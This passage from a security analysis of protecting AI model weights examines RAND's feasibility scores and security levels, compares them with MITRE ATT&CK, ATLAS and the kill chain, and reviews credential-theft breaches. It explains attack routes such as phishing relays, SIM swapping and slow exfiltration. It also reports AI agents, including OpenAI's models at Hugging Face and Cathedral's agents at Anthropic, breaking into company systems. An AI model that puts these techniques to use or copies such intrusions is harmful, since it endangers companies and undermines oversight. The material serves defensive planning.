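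According to RAND, expert opinions of model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Its score of 3 for OC5, a "center of mass" of those opinions, may therefore fall between two groups of experts and match neither group's view. Most experts agreed that all the AI-specific vectors were highly uncertain. A security team should read the 3 as "unknown" rather than as an even chance.

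Experts disagreed about defenses as well as about strong attackers. Some told RAND that the measures in its SL3 benchmark would be enough to stop every class of attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about whether limiting the rate at which data leaves a system is highly effective or useless. Nearly all supported sound basic security infrastructure and confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a chip is processing it.

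The 2026 exercise suggests that such splits may stem from differences in professional background. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some participants with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protections, such as shielding against leaked signals, were necessary or worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly thought them essential against states. The intelligence veterans may know of attacks the others don't, but people in any profession may also overrate the threats they have spent their careers on. The researchers evidently considered this possibility, since one of their categories for analyzing the discussions was the influence of a participant's background or motives.

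Either way, the result depends on who is on the panel. The 2024 panel had 14 AI company employees and six intelligence officers. If those numbers had been reversed, it might well have given side channels a higher score.

### Judging attackers who work in secret

Expert judgement is most useful where public evidence is scarcest. Officials who have seen classified cases can't publish them, but they can tell an interviewer that a score is too low. But readers can't tell whether a score is based on a real operation or a guess, and there are no confirmed thefts of weights to check the scores against.

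Published figures indicate roughly how much states invest in hacking, but not how often their operations succeed. RAND notes that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that the director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Lahav and Nevo cite interviewees from the intelligence community who said the Chinese state directly employs more than 100,000.

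RAND thinks its assessments may well underestimate the threat, partly because states may have methods missing from its list. RAND also mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights unnoticed. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government used its powers to spy on domestic organizations.

The main historical argument for caution concerns TEMPEST, the reading of secrets from the electromagnetic signals that electronic equipment gives off. The public learned of the technique in 1985, when Wim van Eck published a paper on it. Lahav and Nevo say that many states had been using it since the Second World War, and infer that states probably have other unknown methods today.

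The TEMPEST example shows that a whole class of attack can stay secret for 40 years. But people remember it because it worked, and we can't infer from it how many such methods exist now, whether any of them would help steal a large file, or how much to raise any particular score. For OC5, 20 of the 38 scores are already 5, so a secret technique could change only the other 18. These include the disputed score of 3 for side-channel attacks, the group TEMPEST belongs to.

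## How the ratings decide what each security level must defend

RAND assigns defenses against each attack vector to the lowest security level whose attacker class has a feasibility score above 1. Extortion, for example, scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals but 4 for OC3, so defenses against it start at SL3. A score of 1 means an attack has at most a 20 percent chance of success, so each level must address any attack with a higher chance for its attacker class.

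Each level's benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it. Scores never fall as attackers get stronger, so a vector that one level must defend against is also one that every higher level must defend against.

### What each level adds

The table applies the rule to all 38 rows of scores in the RAND report by Nevo and colleagues. RAND groups its measures by what they protect, such as the weights, the network or the staff, rather than by attack vector. The last column therefore gives one measure from each benchmark that would help against at least part of the group.

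| Level | Vectors to defend against | Vectors that enter at this level | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 10 | Flaws with a patch; flaws without a full patch; social engineering; password guessing; exposed credentials; expanding illegitimate access; incorrect configuration; less secure copies; prompt-triggered code execution; planted portable devices | Install software updates within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases |
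| SL2 | 15 | Individual zero-days; flaws in AI software and chips; AI supply-chain compromise; outside services and equipment; outside code | Review the security of vendors and suppliers |
| SL3 | 29 | Zero-days at scale; encryption or authentication flaws; code flaws in access control; secret material that undermines a protocol; less secure access schemes; distillation; access to air-gapped networks; eavesdropping; direct physical access; devices in other locations; vendors with access to information; bribes; extortion; organizationally approved access | Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
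| SL4 | 37 | Intentional backdoors; model extraction; side channels; evading physical access controls; penetrating hardware security; armed break-in; candidate placement; organizational leverage | Vet investors and others in positions of influence |
| SL5 | 38 | Military takeover | Guard the site more heavily than at SL4 |

Most vectors on the SL1 list are ordinary lapses, such as an uninstalled update or a key left in public code. Four of the five vectors added at SL2 involve products or code that a company gets from someone else, and the fifth is the individual zero-day.

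The number of vectors rises most at SL3, by 14. This is partly because OC3 combines criminal syndicates with insiders, and each score reflects whichever group is better at the attack. RAND therefore included in the SL3 benchmark every measure needed against either group. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Under RAND's rule, a developer that makes this commitment must defend against 29 vectors, almost twice as many as at SL2.

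SL4 requires defense against eight more vectors. These eight and military takeover are the nine vectors feasible only for OC4 or OC5. RAND warns that many companies may not have thought about these vectors, but it counts only eight, perhaps because it left out military takeover.

The rule can also require a defense without specifying what it should be, as with military takeover at SL5. No private company can be expected to fight off an army, and RAND's overview of SL5 contains no measure aimed specifically at soldiers. Besides heavier guarding, the most relevant measure is probably a ban on backup ways to recover encryption keys, which might leave soldiers with encrypted files they couldn't open.

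### Adjustments the scores don't explain

RAND based the benchmarks partly on the scores and revised them in repeated consultations with experts to account for layered defenses and interactions between measures. It describes this process as general engagement with the experts' feedback, not a formula, so an outsider can reproduce the list of vectors for each level but not the full list of measures.

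The clearest addition to the ratings is layering. RAND asks for independent security layers at the higher levels: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. None of these numbers is derived from a score. Layers are needed because a company at SL3 or above must assume that an attacker has some access or ability the company doesn't know about. If four layers each had a 30 percent chance of failing, and their failures were independent, all four would fail together less than 1 percent of the time. They would provide much less protection if one administrator could switch off all four.

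One example of independence is in the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which requires traffic between two secure sites to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw or backdoor in one product wouldn't expose the data. The draft lists as an open question whether several such devices in a row can protect a long-distance connection against a state.

Some measures also depend on others. At SL2, RAND wants companies to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, and calls this a prerequisite for many other controls. For example, a company can't log access to a copy it doesn't know exists.

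The benchmarks introduce some defenses earlier than the rule would and others later. Direct physical access scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals, so defenses against it should start at SL3. But the SL1 benchmark already has companies store weights mainly in cloud providers' guarded data centers, probably because the guards come with the service. Prompt-triggered code execution scores 2 for amateurs, so it should be covered at SL1. The SL1 benchmark includes general protections that might limit the damage, but measures to make the model itself more resistant to attack begin only at SL2. Spare copies also score 2 for amateurs, yet SL1 allows some weights to be stored outside the main cloud systems, and the requirement to track copies starts at SL2.

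The rule is best understood as a rough guide to the security level at which a defense should start. It doesn't determine how strong the defense must be, and RAND often tightens the same measure from one level to the next. Software updates, for example, go from "moderately frequent" at SL1 to "very frequent" at SL3.

### What a higher cutoff would change

RAND could have used a stricter test that required a defense only against vectors scoring 3 or more, meaning those with at least about a 40 percent chance of success. The table compares that test with the rule RAND chose.

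| Level | Vectors scoring above 1 (RAND's rule) | Vectors scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 10 | 3 |
| SL2 | 15 | 5 |
| SL3 | 29 | 19 |
| SL4 | 37 | 29 |
| SL5 | 38 | 36 |

With the higher cutoff, SL1 would cover only unpatched flaws, social engineering and exposed credentials. A company at SL2 could ignore spare copies, wrong settings and compromised suppliers, although the experts gave a lone professional a 20 to 40 percent chance of success with each. No level would require a defense against intentional backdoors or military takeover, because both score only 2 even for OC5.

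The low cutoff makes sense at the lower levels. RAND points out that vectors from different categories can often be independent paths to the weights. Heavy spending on one category therefore doesn't make up for neglecting another. Many of the early measures are also cheap, and a company gets some of them by using modern platforms and cloud providers.

The choice is harder at SL4, where measures cost more and reduce productivity more. Of the eight vectors added at that level, five score exactly 2 for OC4: backdoors, model extraction, side channels, penetrating hardware security and armed break-in. With a cutoff of 3, a company could put off defending against four of them until SL5 and ignore backdoors altogether. Experts disagreed sharply about side channels and mostly agreed that extraction was highly uncertain, so either score could easily have been on the other side of the cutoff. A company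 considering an expensive defense against one of these five attacks should look at the evidence for that attack rather than rely on its place in the table.

### Repeated attempts

RAND's cutoff applies to a single operation, but a well-known AI company may face many. If *n* independent attempts each have a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Every row below would get a score of 1.

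| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| 2 percent | 18 percent | 87 percent |
| 10 percent | 65 percent | More than 99 percent |
| 20 percent | 89 percent | More than 99 percent |

An attack with a 2 percent chance of success is far below RAND's cutoff, yet 100 independent attempts would have an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but those operations are spread over foreign governments, armed forces and many companies, so only some would target any one AI developer. Attempts on the same target also aren't independent.

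In these scores, an attempt is a whole operation, and an amateur's operation can last several days. A hundred phishing emails sent in one weekend therefore count as one attempt, and the score for social engineering already allows for them.

The rule still has a gap, because it uses the same cutoff for every class however often that class attacks. Amateurs are numerous, while OC5 covers only a handful of operations. A rule that accounted for frequency would probably move some defenses to lower levels, but not all of them, since repetition doesn't help with an attack that can never work. For amateurs, 28 of the 38 vectors score 1, and the published scores don't distinguish attacks that occasionally succeed from those that are impossible. Splitting the lowest band at 1 or 2 percent would make the table more useful, although experts might find it hard to estimate such small chances.

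The definitions of the levels have a similar weakness. SL4 requires a system that can likely thwart "most" standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. A system that stopped 95 percent of them would seem to meet that definition, but 20 independent operations would still have a 64 percent chance of at least one success. A company could therefore reach SL4 as RAND defines it and still lose its weights within a few years if enough states kept trying.

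### Why the scores can't be multiplied along a chain

Thefts usually take several steps, and multiplying the scores for each step may not give the right chance of the whole theft. Suppose a lone professional plans to trick an employee into revealing a password, use it to gain wider access, and then copy a poorly guarded backup. The scores for these vectors at OC2 are 4, 3 and 2. The midpoints of those scores' bands are 70, 50 and 30 percent, which multiply to about 10 percent.

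This figure is too low. RAND asked experts to include the attacker's ability to carry out any other attacks that the vector requires. If the thief needs a password and wider access to reach the backup, the 30 percent for the backup already allows for the chance of failing to get them, so multiplying by the first two scores counts those obstacles twice. Multiplication would work if each score were the chance of a step succeeding once the earlier steps had succeeded. On RAND's definition, the chance of reaching the backup is closer to 30 percent than to 10.

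The 30 percent figure is not the chance of stealing the weights, because the thief may still have to decrypt the file and get it out of the network unnoticed.

Attackers can also try several routes at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that real campaigns typically combine vectors from different categories "in sequence or in parallel". Three independent routes with a 30 percent chance each would give an attacker a 66 percent chance that at least one worked. The real chance could be lower, because a security team that notices the first attempt may block the other two. Nobody can calculate the chance of a complete theft from the scores without knowing how the routes depend on one another, and RAND didn't try to. It says that attackers' ability to combine vectors affected the security levels only indirectly, through the experts' assessments and recommendations.

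### Scores for a weakly defended target

The scores assume a target at SL1, so they are a sensible basis for deciding which defenses to add. If a criminal group can bribe its way into an SL1 company, a company that wants to stop such groups needs some protection against bribery. But the scores don't measure how well that protection would work.

Social engineering, for example, scores 5 for OC3. By SL3, a company must require hardware security keys for sensitive actions, have more than one person authorize access to the weights, and monitor that access. These measures should bring the chance that a deceived employee helps a thief well below 80 percent, but RAND gives no new score. That chance could be 50 percent or 5 percent, and only 5 percent would fit a system that can "likely thwart" OC3 attackers. The claim that the SL3 benchmark achieves SL3 therefore rests on the experts' overall judgement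 of the measures, not on the ratings in the table.

The exceptions are vectors that consist of defeating a particular defense. For these, the experts assumed the defense was in place, so the score of 3 for penetrating hardware security at OC5 suggests that a top state would have roughly even odds of getting past tamper-resistant devices.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues came closer to measuring defended systems by comparing the strength of attacks and defenses for research insights. RAND's 2024 report has no similar comparison for the 38 ways to steal weights. Real thefts can't provide this evidence either, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case.

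At SL5 the rule no longer helps a company choose which vectors to defend against, because all 38 are feasible for OC5. Thiergart and colleagues start instead from the attacker and the assets to be protected, and plan for some defenses to fail. For example, their physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if other measures fail. Transfers above the limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. This approach depends on the limit holding, but not on estimates of how likely each break-in is.

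A company can also test its own defenses. The SL3 benchmark requires testing by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. The team must also test what an insider could do. At SL4, the company must try to steal its own weights, using both automated and manual methods. These tests measure the defended system directly, but no hired team can imitate an OC5 operation with 1,000 people and years to prepare.

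## Comparison with catalogs of observed attacks: ATT&CK, ATLAS and the kill chain

Security teams had ways to describe attacks long before RAND made its list. Lockheed Martin, an American defense company, divides an intrusion into stages called the kill chain. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains two larger catalogs: ATT&CK, which covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems. RAND drew on this work but organized its list differently, so it omits several steps that most thefts would require. Most routes that don't begin with a computer are missing from the older catalogs.

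### The three models

The kill chain comes from Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin's *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They argued that antivirus and intrusion detection tools focused on vulnerabilities, while the usual incident response methods were designed for cases where an attacker had already got in. They considered this inadequate against well-funded groups that spend years pursuing economic and proprietary secrets.

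NETSCOUT, a network monitoring company, summarizes the seven stages of their model. The attacker researches the target (reconnaissance), packages an exploit with a backdoor (weaponization), sends the package to the victim (delivery), uses a vulnerability to run code (exploitation), installs malware (installation), opens a channel to control it (command and control), and carries out the attack's goal (actions on objectives). Each stage depends on the earlier ones, so a defender can stop the intrusion at any of them.

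ATT&CK is far more detailed. Its "tactics" are an attacker's goals during an intrusion, such as stealing credentials, and its "techniques" are ways to achieve them. MITRE (2026) describes the catalog as "grounded in real-world observations". Version 20 came out on October 13, 2026. According to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the Enterprise section, the most relevant to an AI company, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques, and describes 178 attacker groups and 57 campaigns. Two smaller sections cover mobile devices and industrial control systems.

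The newest version of ATT&CK adds techniques that involve AI, and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government systems. A larger change came in version 19, which split the old Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth (staying unnoticed) and Defense Impairment (weakening or disabling security tools), according to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

ATLAS has the same structure. In the July data file from MITRE (2026), 14 of its 16 tactics correspond to ATT&CK tactics. The other two are AI Model Access, which concerns how much access an attacker has to a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as crafting data to fool the model. ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), to about 101 in May 2026, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and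 Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalog monthly and has expanded its coverage of AI agents.

Some ATLAS techniques have never appeared in a real attack. MITRE grades every ATLAS technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

### Why RAND made its own list

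RAND says its goals differed too much from MITRE's. It wanted to focus on weight theft, spare readers outside the security industry extra terminology and structure, and include actions outside the cyber domain, such as bribery.

These are good reasons, given the report's audience. An official who has to judge a company's security plan can read 38 vectors but probably not 706 techniques and sub-techniques, many of which concern sabotage or extortion. A catalog of observed intrusions would also have been a poor basis for a list of ways to steal weights, because no theft of weights has been publicly confirmed and because the catalog would have left out state methods known only to insiders.

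ATLAS deals with AI but has a broader purpose than RAND's list. CyberDefenders, a security training company, explains that an attacker who has a model's weights can use techniques unavailable to one who can only send it questions. So the weights can be a starting point for a further attack as well as a target of theft. Similarly, an attacker in ATLAS may train an imitation of a model to practice fooling the original, while in RAND's list the imitation is the attacker's goal.

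MITRE added its maturity grades in September 2025, more than a year after RAND published its report. If a future edition of RAND's list included similar grades, readers could see whether the evidence for each vector was a real attack, a laboratory result or an expert's opinion.

RAND calls its vectors a "subset" of a broader kill chain, by which it means everything attackers do in offensive cyber operations. The subset is the actions that directly help an attacker reach the weights and get them out. This description fits phishing better than bribery, which need not be a cyber operation.

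Blocking one stage of the kill chain can end an intrusion, but blocking one vector can leave others open, because many vectors are alternative routes to the weights. A defender needs the list of vectors to see how many routes there are, and the kill chain to see how many chances there are to catch an attacker who has found one.

### One theft in all the schemes

Suppose an attacker finds out who works on training at an AI company and emails one of the engineers a malicious attachment. The engineer opens it, and it installs a program that survives restarts, evades security software and receives commands over the internet. The attacker uses the program to gain administrator privileges, then to find a forgotten checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) and upload it over several weeks so that the traffic doesn't stand out.

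| Step | RAND's vector | Kill chain stage | ATT&CK and ATLAS tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out who works on training | None | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Get an engineer to open the attachment | Social engineering | Weaponization, delivery, exploitation | Initial Access, Execution |
| Survive restarts | None | Installation | Persistence |
| Hide from security software | None | None | Stealth (ATT&CK), Defense Evasion (ATLAS) |
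| Take orders over the internet | None | Command and control | Command and Control |
| Gain an administrator's privileges | Expanding illegitimate access | Actions on objectives | Privilege Escalation |
| Find and copy the checkpoint | Additional, less secure copies | Actions on objectives | Discovery, Collection |
| Upload it slowly | None | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration |

RAND has a vector for only three of the eight steps, but one of them is unusually specific. It covers checkpoints and other files left over from training, which may survive without anyone knowing they exist. A security team is unlikely to think of these files from ATT&CK's general heading of Collection. ATLAS comes closer because MITRE mentions model repositories and cloud storage as common targets, though it doesn't single out forgotten copies there. The kill chain helps least here because it combines the last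 three steps, which distinguish weight theft from other intrusions, into a single stage.

ATLAS fits the middle stages of the attack less well than the table suggests. MITRE defines ATLAS's Defense Evasion tactic as avoiding security software that uses AI, and says that ATLAS's persistence techniques often involve poisoned training data or manipulated models. ATT&CK is the better reference for an ordinary malicious program on an engineer's laptop.

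RAND's benchmarks include defenses against several of the missing steps. At SL3, a company must frequently compare its systems with a known clean configuration, which could expose the hidden program, and must monitor automatically for unusual behavior. SL4 adds hardware protection for monitoring logs, so that an intruder can't easily erase them, and hardware limits on outgoing data. RAND also discusses getting data out of isolated networks, but lists no attack vector for an ordinary upload from a connected one.

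The omission matters more for the ratings. A step without a vector has no feasibility score, so RAND's rule for assigning defenses to security levels can't be applied to it, and the experts had to place defenses against that step by general judgement. RAND published no estimate of whether a lone professional could stay hidden for several weeks. It also published no estimate of whether a criminal syndicate could upload two terabytes unnoticed, although the size of the file is one of the defender's few natural advantages. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, treat the upload as a separate problem and start with an attacker who already has access to the unencrypted weights.

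### Routes that ATT&CK and ATLAS mostly miss

Suppose the attacker bribes the engineer instead, and the engineer logs in as usual and copies the checkpoint onto a drive. ATT&CK can describe what happens on the computer as the use of a valid account to collect and exfiltrate data. But neither ATT&CK nor ATLAS has a tactic for recruiting the engineer, and most steps of the kill chain never happen, because nobody has to deliver or install anything.

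The same is true of an agent who gets hired, an investor who demands access in return for money, or a government that orders a company to hand over its weights. RAND's list covers all three, though the last may not be an attack in MITRE's sense, since the company would be obeying the law.

ATT&CK has moved somewhat closer to RAND on deception. Version 19 added a broad Social Engineering technique that covers manipulation by email, phone, help desk or messaging app, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026). Its sub-techniques, Impersonation and Email Spoofing, involve deceiving people rather than paying or threatening them. A job applicant with a false identity might loosely count as an impersonator, but one who applies under their own name while secretly working for an intelligence service would not.

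ATT&CK and ATLAS cover physical attacks only partially. ATT&CK includes malicious USB drives and unauthorized hardware connected to a network, but these entries describe what the device does once it is plugged in, not how someone got past the guards. ATLAS has an entry for "physical countermeasures". In the copy kept by MISP, a project for sharing information about threats, the term refers to things like printed stickers, disguises and laser pointers that confuse a model or its sensors, not to armed break-ins.

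These gaps affect 12 of RAND's 38 vectors, the ones in its physical and human intelligence categories. The gaps are understandable in catalogs written mainly for people who monitor computers, because a bribe doesn't show up in a server's logs. But a company that relied on ATT&CK and ATLAS alone could easily overlook hiring, investors and guards in its security plan.

### What each scheme is good for

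ATT&CK is most useful to people who detect intruders. Version 20 of the Enterprise section includes 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics, which describe what to look for in a system's records. A team can also imitate a technique safely and see whether an alarm goes off. Atomic Red Team, a free collection of small tests, is organized by ATT&CK technique for this purpose. Red Canary (2026), a security company, describes how an analyst used these tests in a home lab to practice detecting misuse of PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool.

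MITRE is starting to offer similar help for AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts for rehearsing attacks that manipulate a company's chatbot through its prompts. Defenders can also use incident records to see where defenses would do the most good. Sundar (2026) reports in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that MITRE mapped several incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts without constant supervision, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers relied on.

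RAND's list can't support this kind of work. A company reading the entry "Additional, less secure copies" would know to search for stray checkpoints, but not which events in its logs would reveal that someone else had found one. RAND instead offers a way to decide which attackers a system should resist and which routes those attackers could use.

ATT&CK is weaker on that question, because the number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor measure of how dangerous the attacker is. In *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic mapped to ATT&CK the behavior of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In a related analysis, it gave an espionage campaign from November 2025 its maximum risk score of 100, although the campaign used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers did. The difference was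 that an AI agent coordinated the work. RAND's classes instead measure people, time, money and access, which is closer to what a company needs to know, though an agent that replaces skilled staff makes that measure less reliable too.

### Whether to combine them

A company could use RAND's list to decide which attackers and routes to defend against, then use ATT&CK to fill in the steps between them. In the theft above, the company would look for old checkpoints because of RAND's list and use ATT&CK to find ways to detect the hidden program and the upload. ATT&CK's shared vocabulary would also help with the outside testing that RAND requires at SL3, because the testers could record each technique they used and the company could check which ones it had noticed. RAND has already made a similar link in an appendix that relates its security measures to the Cybersecurity Framework of the US standards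 agency NIST.

Upkeep is the most obvious drawback. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) notes that ATT&CK gets a new major version twice a year. Five have come out since RAND published its list, and anyone who had linked RAND's vectors to ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic would have had to redo those links in April. ATLAS changes every month.

A full merger could also distort priorities. Technical entries would outnumber RAND's human and physical ones so heavily that a company could cover 95 percent of the combined catalog and still have no defense against bribery. Coverage is an unreliable measure even within ATT&CK. Teams often color in the techniques they can detect, but the colored map doesn't show how deep or how good that detection is. CTID promotes a method for measuring both in its *Blog Posts*. RAND's scores wouldn't carry over either, because a lone professional's score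 of 4 for social engineering as a whole doesn't mean a 4 for each sub-technique.

A company could get most of the benefit, with much less upkeep, by linking the catalogs only for the routes it has decided to defend against. RAND's list needs separate entries, with feasibility scores, for staying undetected and for moving the weights out.

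## Incident records: stolen credentials and identities

Four of RAND's 38 vectors use credentials that an organization has legitimately issued. An attacker can trick an employee into giving up a credential, guess a password, find a key left exposed, or use initial access to collect more powerful credentials. Public records describe many breaches of these kinds, including breaches at several AI companies in 2026.

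### Why weak attackers score well

Nevo and colleagues give these vectors some of the highest scores for attackers with little money or skill.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Password guessing | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Social engineering is cheap, and an attacker who writes to hundreds of employees needs only one to respond. RAND cites a phishing service that could get past multifactor authentication and rented for $400 a month, which is within an amateur's $1,000 budget.

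Stealing exposed credentials takes even less skill, because the attacker only has to look for them. In a survey that RAND cites, 57 percent of employees wrote passwords on sticky notes and 62 percent shared them by text message or email. On GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, about 5.5 of every 1,000 changes contained an unprotected key, password or other secret.

Guessing passwords also takes few resources, but it scores lower. Six percent of all passwords are among the 1,000 most common, so a company with 100 employees and no password rules could expect about six of them to use one. However, the scores are for a target that already has multifactor login, so a guessed password is often not enough to get in. This is probably why even a standard state operation scores only a 3.

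Expanding illegitimate access depends more on skill, since an intruder has to find further credentials and work out which systems they give access to. In the hack of the Sands casino company, attackers entered through a poorly protected test server, extracted a senior systems engineer's credentials and used them to compromise the rest of the network.

### How a login becomes access

When an employee logs in, the identity system checks the password and any second factor, such as a code from a phone. It then issues a session token, a temporary credential that the browser sends with each later request so the employee doesn't have to log in again. The account's privileges determine what the employee can read or change. Many companies use single sign-on, in which one login gives access to email, chat, code and internal tools.

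An attacker who copies a valid session token may not need the password or second factor until the token expires or the company revokes it. Some attackers instead forge tokens, as in the SolarWinds breach, or compromise the login provider, as in the Okta breach.

Programs need accounts as well. The software that answers customers' questions has to load the model's weights at any hour, with nobody present to confirm the login on a phone. It uses a service account, which logs in with a stored key or certificate, and some of these keys stay valid for months. The service account that loads the model may be more useful to a weight thief than an engineer's login, because many engineers don't have permission to read the full file.

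### Why some second factors fail

Common second factors stop an attacker who has only a password, but a fake login page can collect both the password and the second factor. When an employee types a password and six-digit code into the page, the attacker's software passes them within seconds to the real site, which then issues the attacker a session token. If the second factor is an app that asks the user to tap "approve", an attacker can pester or persuade the user into tapping. Codes sent by text message are vulnerable to SIM swapping, in which a criminal gets the victim's phone number transferred to another phone. RAND cites a ring that stole $400 million in cryptocurrency from 50 Americans this way.

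A hardware security key is a small device that closes this gap. When an employee registers it with a site, the device creates a secret key tied to that site's web address. At each login, the browser gives the device the address of the page the employee is visiting. The device then uses the matching secret key to sign a random message from the site. A fake page has a different address, so it gets no valid signature even if the employee is fooled. The employee also has no code to read out over the phone. RAND introduces security keys at SL2, after ordinary multifactor login at SL1.

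Security keys protect only the login. Malicious software on a laptop can steal the session token after a genuine login, and a service account's exposed key works without any security key. (A bribed employee can log in for the attacker, too.)

### Recovery and emergency accounts

Employees lose their security keys, so companies need a way to let them back in. If the help desk will register a new device for anyone who sounds convincing on the phone, an attacker can bypass the security key by calling. Account recovery therefore needs checks about as strong as the login it replaces.

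Experts told RAND that certain people have emergency, or "break glass", access even to systems with several layers of access control and encryption. Someone in operations, the legal department or law enforcement may be able to obtain every relevant encryption key in an emergency or for compliance. RAND was particularly concerned because this access bypasses many defenses, opens material that is hard to reach any other way, and is sometimes held by departments with little technical knowledge.

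This warning rests on what the experts said, and RAND gives no example of a breach through such an account. It is still plausible, because a company needs emergency access to repair its identity system if that system fails. The company can make this access harder to abuse by splitting the credential between two people, storing it offline and setting off an alarm whenever anyone uses it.

### Uber, Lapsus$ and LastPass

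In 2022 an attacker got into Uber by deceiving an employee, and used deception again to get past the company's authentication app. According to RAND, the attacker then used stolen credentials to enter Uber's account with SentinelOne, a security product, and used that account to run code on more machines and keep access to them. The same person allegedly broke into the video game developer Rockstar Games a few days later.

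Lapsus$, a loosely organized group that included teenagers, used deception and SIM swapping to access sensitive information at companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung. These are wealthy technology companies, so the cases support the high scores for social engineering. A group using the same name appeared in the 2026 Mercor breach.

The LastPass attackers exploited a flaw in software on an employee's personal computer, recorded the employee's keystrokes, and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. Because LastPass stores its customers' passwords, the breach also put a vast number of those at risk.

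All three cases show that attackers can use stolen identities to get into valuable systems. They are weaker evidence that model weights can be stolen this way, because far fewer employees need to copy weights than source code or internal documents.

### AI companies in 2026

The clearest credential theft at a leading AI developer began with TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building websites. On May 11, a hacking group called TeamPCP published 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The files infected two OpenAI employees' devices and stole credentials from some of the code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it had found no evidence that anyone had misused the credentials or compromised its intellectual property,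 which would include weights. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company had to replace those certificates.

OpenAI was already introducing settings that would have blocked the download, but the two devices didn't have them yet. Cleaning up after such a theft is also difficult. Grafana Labs, a software company hit by the same attack, believed it had replaced every affected credential but had missed one, according to its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*.

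In June, three researchers at the security startup Hacktron gained access to OpenAI's internal code (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*). They first uploaded a malicious image to OpenAI's user forum to exploit a flaw in an image-processing tool. The tool's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the forum software still lacked the fix. The researchers then found a misconfiguration in the single sign-on system, which served both the forum and sensitive internal systems. They took over an employee's account and reached the code, which reportedly included OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". The reported access was to code, not weights, and OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of hearing about it.

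Hacktron's route combined a known flaw, a wrong setting and an expansion of illegitimate access. Under RAND's rule, companies should defend against all three starting at SL1. The weak point was a public forum, which the company may not have seen as a route to its research code.

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and accessed production credentials and some internal data, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The article doesn't establish whether any private weights were exposed. Many of the models on Hugging Face are already public.

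In October, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in outside business software. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic said they had not touched its AI code or model weights, according to the Chinese news report *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026). Nobody reported a stolen password, but the incident belongs here because business applications connected to a company's systems often have standing permissions of their own, as service accounts do. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report and called this a common and difficult problem, but thought Anthropic could have managed it better.

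Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, suffered two breaches in October. In the first, criminals stole billing information and secrets that give people or programs access to systems. In the second, they reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, lists "datasets and other AI-related data" among the material they accessed, which leaves open whether it included any customer's private model. Uber was again a victim. It said in breach notices that hackers had used the provider's stolen internal credentials to enter its account, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*. Fireworks suspected a group that steals access to AI models to use or sell, which can make money without moving terabytes of weights.

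### From a laptop to the weights

The table shows the usual path from a developer's laptop to a usable copy of the weights, and how far along it the intruders in these cases got.

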